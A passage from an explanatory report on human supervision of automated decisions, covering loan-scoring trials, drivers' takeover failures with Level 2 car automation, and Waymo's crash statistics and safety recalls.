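A score can also change how people work before they see it. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose loans to very small firms averaged less than $1,300. These firms have no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then considers the application. If it cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which cost the bank money.

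For four months, in eight branches, the researchers assigned each application at random to one of three procedures:

- The committee decided without a score.
- The committee saw the score while it was deciding.
- The committee made a provisional decision, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

Giving loan committees a credit score reduced the share of undecided cases by more than 40%. But when committees made a provisional decision first, three-quarters of the improvement came before they saw the score, and they did not reverse their decisions afterwards. They also spent longer on difficult applications. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that expecting a score gave committees a stronger incentive to use what they already knew, possibly because members worried about looking like poor judges of risk.

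BancaMia's committees behaved very differently from the students in the drone experiment, who reversed more than half of their answers when a robot disagreed. A committee member had visited the business, and the bank calculated the score from the file the committee had just read, so the score was unlikely to surprise them.

The researchers also compared the eight branches with similar ones that had no scores. Defaults fell and profits rose in the branches with scores. This comparison is weaker than the trial because the researchers did not assign branches at random. It also covers a narrow group of applicants, since officers bring forward only those they consider promising and the committees reject very few of them. The data therefore exclude people whom officers turned away in the field.

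### Soft information in the records

In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2019) define hard information as quantitative, easy to store and independent of the person who collects it. Soft information lacks these properties. A loan officer's count of occupied restaurant tables is quantitative, but only that officer can vouch for it. Soft information can also become hard. Once a model can analyse a firm's social media accounts, a lender who follows the same accounts loses an advantage, which would fit the results of the slider trial.

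Loan officers do not always use soft information well. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2019) studied the records of a large American credit union whose officers had considerable authority over loans, and found that officers' biases distorted their reading of soft information and led to worse loans. Findings from other loan records are mixed. Costello and colleagues cite Degryse and colleagues (2013), who found that officers' discretion helped to predict defaults, and Puri, Rocholl and Steffen (2011), who found that loans approved through discretion performed no differently from others.

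Soft information can also affect a model that doesn't use it. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examined American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, made between 1997 and 2006. Over this period, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who saw credit scores and a few other figures. Lenders came to set interest rates using only those figures, so they had less reason to collect soft information. Examples in University of Michigan News' *Subprime mortgage crisis* include how secure a borrower's job was and whether a large expense was coming up.

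A small example shows why this ruins a model. Take 100 applicants with the same credit score, of whom 50 have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and 50 have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. A lender that keeps its loans asks about jobs, and approves all the secure applicants and ten of the insecure ones. It can expect five defaults in 60 loans:

(50 × 5% + 10 × 25%)/60 ≈ 8%

A statistician who studies these loans will conclude that people with this score default about 8% of the time. The lender then starts to sell its loans, stops asking about jobs and approves everyone:

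(50 × 5% + 50 × 25%)/100 = 15%

The default rate has almost doubled, although the score and the model are unchanged. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that patterns in past data can disappear when people's incentives change.

The mortgage records fit this account. Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted to earlier loans predicted too few defaults among later ones, especially for borrowers for whom soft information was most useful. A general fall in house prices would not easily explain that pattern. But default models have also failed on mortgages from a period when hardly any lenders sold loans to private investors in this way, so changed incentives cannot be the only cause.

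A bank that replaces its officers with a model faces a similar danger if the model has learned only from loans that officers had already screened. Part of the model's good record is then due to the officers' screening. Such a model can still work well, as the car company's equation did better than its underwriters for years. But testing the model on old loans would not reveal the problem, because officers had screened those too.

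### Unequal treatment

Bias in human lending is hard to prove from approval rates alone, because groups of applicants may differ in ways the researcher cannot see. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2019) studies a high-interest British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random. Some borderline applicants therefore got a loan from a lenient examiner, while a strict examiner refused similar ones. The researchers used these differences between examiners to estimate the profit on borderline borrowers. If examiners apply one standard to everybody, borderline borrowers from every group should be about equally profitable.

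Borderline immigrant and older borrowers brought in more long-run profit than other borderline borrowers, so the examiners had been holding them to a higher standard. There was no significant bias on the short-run measure the company used to judge its examiners. Dobbie and colleagues attribute the problem to that measure, because the examiners were doing what the company rewarded. A model trained on the same measure would probably have treated these applicants similarly.

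Jansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Bartlett and colleagues that found some evidence that automated lenders discriminate less than people do. They also cite Fuster and colleagues (2019), who found fewer defaults among mortgages from financial technology companies than among those from traditional lenders, but attributed the difference to safer borrowers choosing the technology companies. Borrowers' choice of lender also complicates comparisons of how the two kinds of lender treat minorities. Random assignment removes this problem, but the car trial recorded only the ethnic make-up of the area around each dealership. The machine's profit advantage was about the same regardless of that make-up. This is weak evidence about fairness because it compares profits across neighbourhoods instead of individual borrowers' access to loans.

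A more accurate model can also widen a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%, and its crude old model puts everyone in groups A and B at 9%. A better model then separates the applicants within each group:

| | Low risk | High risk | Average risk | Approved by the old model | Approved by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
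| 100 people in group A | 80 people at 6% | 20 people at 21% | 9% | 100 | 80 |
| 100 people in group B | 50 people at 3% | 50 people at 15% | 9% | 100 | 50 |

The new model assesses every applicant's risk correctly and applies the same rule to all of them. Yet it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B, whereas the old model approved everyone. People would disagree about whether this is unfair, and more data on defaults would not settle it.

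A lending model is easier to test for bias than a loan officer. An auditor can run the same application twice, changing only the applicant's age, and see whether the decision changes. The test is unreliable with a loan officer, who would remember the first application.

### How much of this banks have automated

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The survey covered 118 firms across the whole financial sector, and nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. AI automated decisions to some degree in 55% of the uses that firms reported, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), but fully autonomous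 decisions were rare.

These figures do not measure the share of loan decisions that machines make, because the survey counts each use of AI once, whether it covers ten loan decisions a year or ten million. Some firms may also not regard an old regression scorecard as AI, although it can approve and refuse people without human involvement, as the car company's equation did. Automated lending could therefore be much more common than the survey suggests.

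The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority opened another survey in 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the 2024 figure.

In *When Models Fail*, Khoei notes that some American car lenders automate a large share of their decisions while others rely mainly on people, which is puzzling if automation is more profitable. She proposes that human underwriters act as insurance against shocks missing from a model's training data, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. If so, a trial in ordinary years would understate the value of human underwriters.

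The randomised trials at the car company, Credit2B and BancaMia all began before banks could use today's language models, so they cannot show how well such a model would assess a loan. In 2024, foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as language models, already made up 17% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey, though most of those uses probably did not involve approving loans.

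Banks also buy much of their AI from the same companies. A third of the uses in the 2024 survey came from outside suppliers, and the three largest accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. This matters to applicants whom a model misjudges. Suppose each of five banks has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing the bakery. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse is

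0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

If all five use the same model and the same data, it is 20%, and applying elsewhere does not help.

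## Experiments with drivers supervising automation

A Level 2 car steers and brakes, usually well, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when it is about to make a mistake. She may have three seconds to do so, while a loan officer who doubts a model's score can come back to the file later. Researchers have tested how well drivers supervise these cars in simulators, on test tracks and in cars that volunteers drove for a month.

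### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped van. To take over, the driver must

1. notice the van, or a warning about it,
2. look at the road, if she was looking elsewhere,
3. understand what is happening and choose between braking and steering,
4. move her hands to the wheel or her foot to the pedal, and
5. brake or steer.

The car keeps moving during every step. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a delay of three seconds uses up 90 metres. If she then brakes hard, losing 7 metres a second of speed every second, she needs another

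30²/(2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

to stop. The van therefore has to be at least 154 metres away when it comes into view, unless she can steer around it.

Some systems issue a take-over request, which is a sound, message or vibration that tells the driver to resume control. The software can do this only if it detects that it has reached a limit. If the sensors miss a van ahead, the driver gets no request and has to realise for herself that the car is not going to brake. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) point out that most evidence on emergencies comes from systems that alert the driver, whereas a Level 2 driver may get no alert.

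### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to intervene, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 82 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgency explains much of that range, because drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A slow takeover can therefore be more careful than a fast one, in which the driver may jerk the wheel dangerously.

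The table shows what lengthened takeovers in experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| | Extra time | Extra distance at 30 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| A request that the driver can only see, compared with one she can hear | 1.41 seconds | 42 metres |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds | 40 metres |
| Having her eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds | 36 metres |
| Taking over for the first time, compared with the second | 1.00 second | 30 metres |
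| No request at all | 0.58 seconds | 17 metres |

The figures for visual requests and closed eyes come from five or fewer studies each. Age made no consistent difference, even between drivers aged about 20 and about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly when there is no rush.

The average response time of 2.72 seconds looks optimistic because practice makes drivers faster. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, whereas a car owner may drive for a year before her first emergency. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where people may respond more slowly because they know they cannot get hurt.

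Drivers using Level 2 automation took 2.14 seconds on average to take back control, compared with 2.80 seconds at higher levels, where the car monitors the road and the driver may do something else. But only 62 of the 520 average times came from Level 2. Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, as most Level 2 systems require.

Crashes depend on the slowest responses, which an average can hide. If 100 drivers each take 3 seconds to respond, the average is 3 seconds. It is also 3 seconds if 98 of them take 2.8 seconds and two take 12.8. If the car is six seconds from hitting a van, everyone in the first group at least responds before impact, but the two slow drivers in the second group hit the van before braking.

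### Looking at an obstacle and hitting it

A driver who sees an obstacle may still not realise that she has to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* with 106 Volvo Cars employees on a track near Gothenburg. Each supervised an automated car that followed another car almost perfectly for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h. The leading car then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, and the obstacle came fully into view about three seconds before the following car would reach it.

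The car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers, who had only brief instructions. Eleven of them had looked away for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The other 76 drivers had clearer instructions and received reminders when they looked away too long, but their car did not brake for the obstacle or warn them about it.

| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
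|---|---|---|
| Written manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object. The classroom training had covered this limitation, with an example of the car failing to detect something in the road. Seven of the nine who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel. With only 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from that rule, but the rule clearly did not solve the problem.

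Pipkorn and colleagues used video of the same 76 drivers to time each step. All but one kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, and nearly half never steered.

Victor and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' expectations. After half an hour of faultless automated driving, the drivers assumed that the car would deal with the obstacle, so they watched and waited. One said afterwards, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, but she worried about operators whose attention lapses, whereas these drivers were looking straight at the obstacle when they failed to act.

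The drivers' ratings of their trust in the car fit this account. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who said they had trusted it to handle the obstacle, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Half of the low-trust drivers were steering by 1.9 seconds before they reached the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the high-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just crashed may explain her inaction by saying she had trusted the car. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

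Attention also mattered, more than the paper's emphasis on "eyes on threat" suggests. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. The same drivers may have trusted the car, looked away more and then been slower to understand what they saw.

None of the 76 drivers faced the obstacle while driving manually, so the study can't show how many would have hit it anyway. It seems unlikely that 28% of attentive drivers would hit a stationary car when driving manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that did include manual driving, supports that view. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation on, and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully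 developed.

### A month in an ordinary car

Half an hour on a test track cannot show what drivers do after months of commuting. They may learn where the car fails and watch for it, or they may trust it more with every uneventful trip. The track study weakly suggests that one failure is not enough to teach drivers to watch for the next. For the 16 drivers with the written manual, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Six of them did not steer back, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

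The participants also knew they were in a study. Researchers sat in the back seat, and some drivers said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. This could have made them more passive than they would be on a motorway, or more careful, because most people drive better when someone is watching.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has studied drivers in conditions closer to ordinary use. Electronics360 reports that IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat a sandwich with the system on than when driving unaided, and that some did so more as the weeks passed. Drivers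 choose when to switch such a system on, so if they mostly use it on quiet motorways, the road rather than the automation may explain part of the extra distraction.

In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings (Malay Mail, 2024), or about one every 5 km. They typically responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

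Autopilot at that time monitored attention only through a sensor that measured force on the wheel, so drivers could pass the check with a nudge. David Harkey, the IIHS president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel regularly if they learn that this counts as paying attention. Many drivers did so while they carried on with whatever was distracting them. They resemble the loan officer who accepts every score within ten seconds, since in both cases the record shows supervision whether or not the person was paying attention.

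### Whether better monitoring would help

The IIHS concludes that cars need better monitoring. A camera pointed at the driver's face is much harder to fool with a nudge, and some Level 2 cars already have one. The Volvo track study partly supports this conclusion. In that study, a researcher watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders, much as a good camera system would. Shortly before the obstacle appeared, drivers spent 93% of the time looking at the road with reminders, compared with 76% without them. More than a quarter still crashed. The reminders got drivers to watch the road but did not correct their belief that the car would act.

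Many alerts on real cars also come too late for a sudden hazard. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one of Nissan's systems alerted an inattentive driver by sound and display after about six seconds and pulsed the brakes after about 21. At 30 metres a second, the car would have travelled about 180 metres before the alert and 630 before the brakes pulsed. Seven other systems had not given an alert in two forms, such as sound and display, after 15 seconds. These alerts could still rescue a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road.

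An alert about the hazard itself works much better. In a similar test-track experiment, the car alerted drivers to take over before the car ahead changed lanes and revealed roadworks. All of them took over well in advance and none crashed. But a system can only give that warning if it can predict that the driver will need to take over, and the Volvo drivers hit objects that their car could not detect.

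Designers could instead try to change what drivers expect. Some systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an online survey of 1,260 owners, in which drivers with such systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel. The survey did not observe how they drove, and having hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes on the track. Shared steering might still help if it reminds drivers that they are driving.

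Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build cars that do not rely on the driver, as developers of Level 4 cars are attempting, or make it unmistakable that the system only assists the driver. Automatic emergency braking goes furthest in the second direction, because the person drives and the car brakes when she fails to. In WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), Harkey counts it among the most effective safety features.

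### Do Level 2 cars crash less?

Even a driver who supervises badly may be safer with automation than without it. Suppose that ten times in every million kilometres, a car meets a situation it cannot handle, and its driver fails to step in 28% of the time, resulting in 2.8 crashes per million kilometres. If engineers cut those situations to one per million kilometres, and the driver then becomes so complacent that she misses 60% of them, the crash rate falls to 0.6. Track experiments can estimate how often drivers miss a hazard, but measuring how often the hazard arises requires records from ordinary roads.

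Crash records do not yet show a clear benefit from partial automation. The IIHS and a sister organisation studied crash data on Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Cars.com's *IIHS Study Says Partial Automation May Not Prevent Crashes* reports fewer crashes in cars with the underlying technologies, lane centring and cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. These technologies may not be the cause, because cars that have them often have automatic emergency braking as well, and the people who pay for them may drive differently. If crashes drop as much on town streets, where few drivers switch lane centring on, as elsewhere, something else is probably responsible.

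The institute's staff describe the evidence differently. Its researcher Jessica Jermakian told Motor1 that the institute does not see a benefit in the data from combining the two technologies. In July 2026 Harkey told WTOP that partial automation can have "a positive safety benefit", though he worried about distraction. Jermakian's statement deserves more weight because it concerns the crash data, while Harkey was talking about what the systems can do.

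The most recent concern is about hands-free systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two crashes in 2024 in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stopped vehicles, killing three people. According to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, one of the cars was travelling at nearly 75 mph at night in San Antonio while its driver looked for a charging station. Investigators found no evidence that he or the car tried to slow down or swerve. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called such systems "convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

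The San Antonio crash closely resembles the Volvo experiment, with a stationary vehicle ahead and neither driver nor car responding, except that this driver may not have been looking. Two crashes are not enough to tell how often this happens per kilometre. Prosecutors charged the driver in the other crash, in Philadelphia, with homicide while driving under the influence, and that driver might have crashed in any car. The United States has no clear government standards for these systems, so they vary greatly between makers, and a good or bad record for one is weak evidence about the others.

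## Crash records of driverless cars

Nobody inside a driverless Level 4 car has to correct its mistakes, so its crash record comes close to measuring the machine's driving alone, although remote staff sometimes advise it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the fullest record. It opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers do on ordinary city streets. The evidence on deaths and motorway driving is weaker, and the evidence for other companies is weaker still.

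### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In *Rise of the machines: crash experiences of highly automated vehicles and human drivers* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cite an estimate that American drivers failed to report more than half of their crashes in 2019. Companies running automated cars, by contrast, had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

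In this preprint, the researchers tried to count only the crashes that a human driver would have reported to the police. They took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down in stages.

| | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from companies to NHTSA | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
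| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

The researchers first removed duplicate reports, which existed because General Motors owned Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, and both firms reported every Cruise crash. They then removed 241 incidents because the car was on private land, a person was driving, the event did not amount to a crash or, in two cases, the description was too incomplete to judge.

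For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. Repair costs and towing did not reliably show how serious a crash was, because a light knock can break a sensor and disable a driverless car. The researchers always counted a crash in which an airbag went off, and usually left out one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

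Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and only Waymo publishes usable mileage figures for its driverless cars. For human drivers, the researchers took crash data from state police records and mileage from federal road statistics. They left out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

### Crashes per million miles

| | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
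|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Waymo had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. That is 81% lower, with a confidence interval of 68% to 89%. Seven more Waymo crashes had no record of injury severity. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be 0.42, which is still 72% below the human rate.

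The Austin result rests on two crashes, where human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's crash rate would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers, and with one more, 55% higher. The San Francisco result is more informative because it is based on 25 crashes, but a rough interval for it still runs from 4% to 56% lower than the human rate.

Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where people crash most, so the overall figure might make Waymo look safer than it is. Weighting the human crash rates by where Waymo drove reduces the difference only from 68% to 67%.

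Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times in two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, though chance could just about explain the gap. These figures do not support the worry some people have that a cautious robotaxi will brake for no reason and get hit from behind. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but three crashes are too few to draw a useful conclusion.

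### How fair the comparison is

The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers excluded. Before these exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, far above the human rate. Most of these were probably scrapes that no driver would report. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes they left out.

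Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports. These signs appeared in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. They conclude that they probably counted too many crashes against the cars. That seems doubtful, because the "no" group is by far the largest. On those percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. If the percentages also hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, its total rises from 64 to about 83 and its advantage shrinks from 68% to about 59%. The 59% is probably too low, because police may come more readily to a crash with a robotaxi.

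Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose drivers in that state cover 10% of all miles. For the other drivers to be as good as Waymo, the bad 10% would have to crash about 23 times as often as they do:

(4.06 − 0.9 × 1.28)/0.1 ≈ 29 crashes per million miles

That is hard to believe of everyone who glances at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver probably still crashes more often than a Waymo car, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It gives a similar answer about taxi drivers, who might be a better match for a robotaxi. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), thinks self-driving cars should meet a higher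 standard, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

Slow streets could also explain part of the gap in injuries. Almost half of Waymo's counted crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although police recorded no limit for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not compare crash rates on streets with the same limit. Location could have the opposite effect, because crashes are generally more frequent in dense areas and Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco, while the human figures cover a wider area that includes Oakland.

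Finally, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo car, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 with an empty one. If crashes with empty cars had led to these outcomes as often as crashes with occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Treating all 29 as injury crashes gives 0.58 per million miles, which is 61% below the human rate. Empty cars therefore account for some, but not most, of the 81% difference.

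### Waymo's own figures

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes that set off any airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It points out that its airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, which helps answer the objection about missing passengers. In Austin, where it has driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes, so the earlier result there was probably due to a small sample.

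Waymo compiled these figures about its own product, and they still exclude motorways. But it takes its crash counts from reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data for others to check.

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes is close to the IIHS's 81%, but the two were calculated very differently. Waymo counts every alleged injury, so the rate it reports for its own cars is higher than the IIHS's, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its human rate is also higher, at 3.77, because it adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For San Francisco it uses a human rate of 6.71, about five times the figure in the IIHS study. Both adjustments are reasonable, but a benchmark that can change this much should be treated with suspicion. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison, between Waymo's broad count of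 0.67 and the IIHS's unadjusted human rate of 1.49, Waymo's cars have less than half as many injury crashes per mile.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles. It found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the difference isn't due to people driving older cars, though Waymo again collaborated on the study.

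### What the absence of deaths proves

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in their period. People in the same places had 4,895 fatal-crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or about 0.022 per million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have brought

0.022 × 50 = 1.1

If fatal crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing none when 1.1 are due is

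*e*⁻¹·¹ ≈ 0.33

Average human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. Even a fleet twice as deadly would have had an 11% chance. A company needs about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Waymo has since passed that distance, but it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. That explanation looks out of date, because at the human rate, cars would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and the chance of none would be only about one in 400.

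Its combined figure for serious injuries and deaths implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. This large difference does not establish that the cars have a lower death rate. If all three crashes were fatal, the record would be compatible with the human rate, at which six deaths would be expected and three or fewer would occur about 15% of the time.

### One fault in every car

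Waymo's average crash rate is low, but its cars have still had faults that affect the whole fleet. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then set off again while children might still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus. The fault caused no collisions, but it was a common-mode failure, present in all 3,067 cars.

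Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November, but the update did not fully fix the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

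Austin's school district documented 19 of these incidents, including one in which a student was crossing in front of the car. Human drivers also pass illegally, and School Transportation News reports that the district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently in a year. But Waymo's cars are a very small part of Austin's traffic. They averaged about 1.1 million miles a month there between January 2025 and June 2026. If they drove that much in the first three months of the school year, their 19 passes amount to between five and six per million miles. The rate for human drivers is about 0.7 per million miles, based on 7,000 passes and the 9.4 billion miles that people drove in a year on the area's ordinary roads.

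This comparison is crude, partly because the school district covers only part of that area. Still, the cars may well have been worse than people at stopping for school buses while crashing less overall.

In at least one case after the update, a remote assistant's mistake reversed a car's correct decision to stop. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. Its system was uncertain whether the bus had its signals on, so it sent the question to a remote assistant in Michigan. The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Six vehicles in all passed that bus.

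Waymo opened motorways to passengers in November 2025, after the period that the IIHS studied. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that five cars entered closed motorway lanes in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven drove between cones into roadworks near San Francisco on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said this happened because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

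Waymo suspended motorway trips in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and returned to motorways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into roadworks south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's motorways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

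Waymo stopped motorway driving across the country. It also recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall documents list 11 incidents involving closed lanes since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or injury. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

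In another recall, Waymo reported in May 2026 that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company recalled them again in November because of problems at intersections where police direct traffic by hand, after a collision in which something briefly hid an officer from the car's view.

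The crash figures for city streets still hold, but these problems limit how far ahead we can predict from them. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, but events such as seven cars entering roadworks on the same day are not independent. The figures also average over many software releases, so they cannot show that the next one will be as safe.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, asks when a company should take its cars off the road. He notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay away during school-bus hours and that the company refused. It could also have put a safety driver in each car. Waymo generally argues that its cars already crash less than people do, so more people would die if it waited for perfect technology. That is a good argument against withdrawing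 the whole service, but a weak one against pausing it for the few hours a day when the company knows that its cars break the law. A pause would have lost Waymo some fares and reduced public safety very little.

### What other operators disclose

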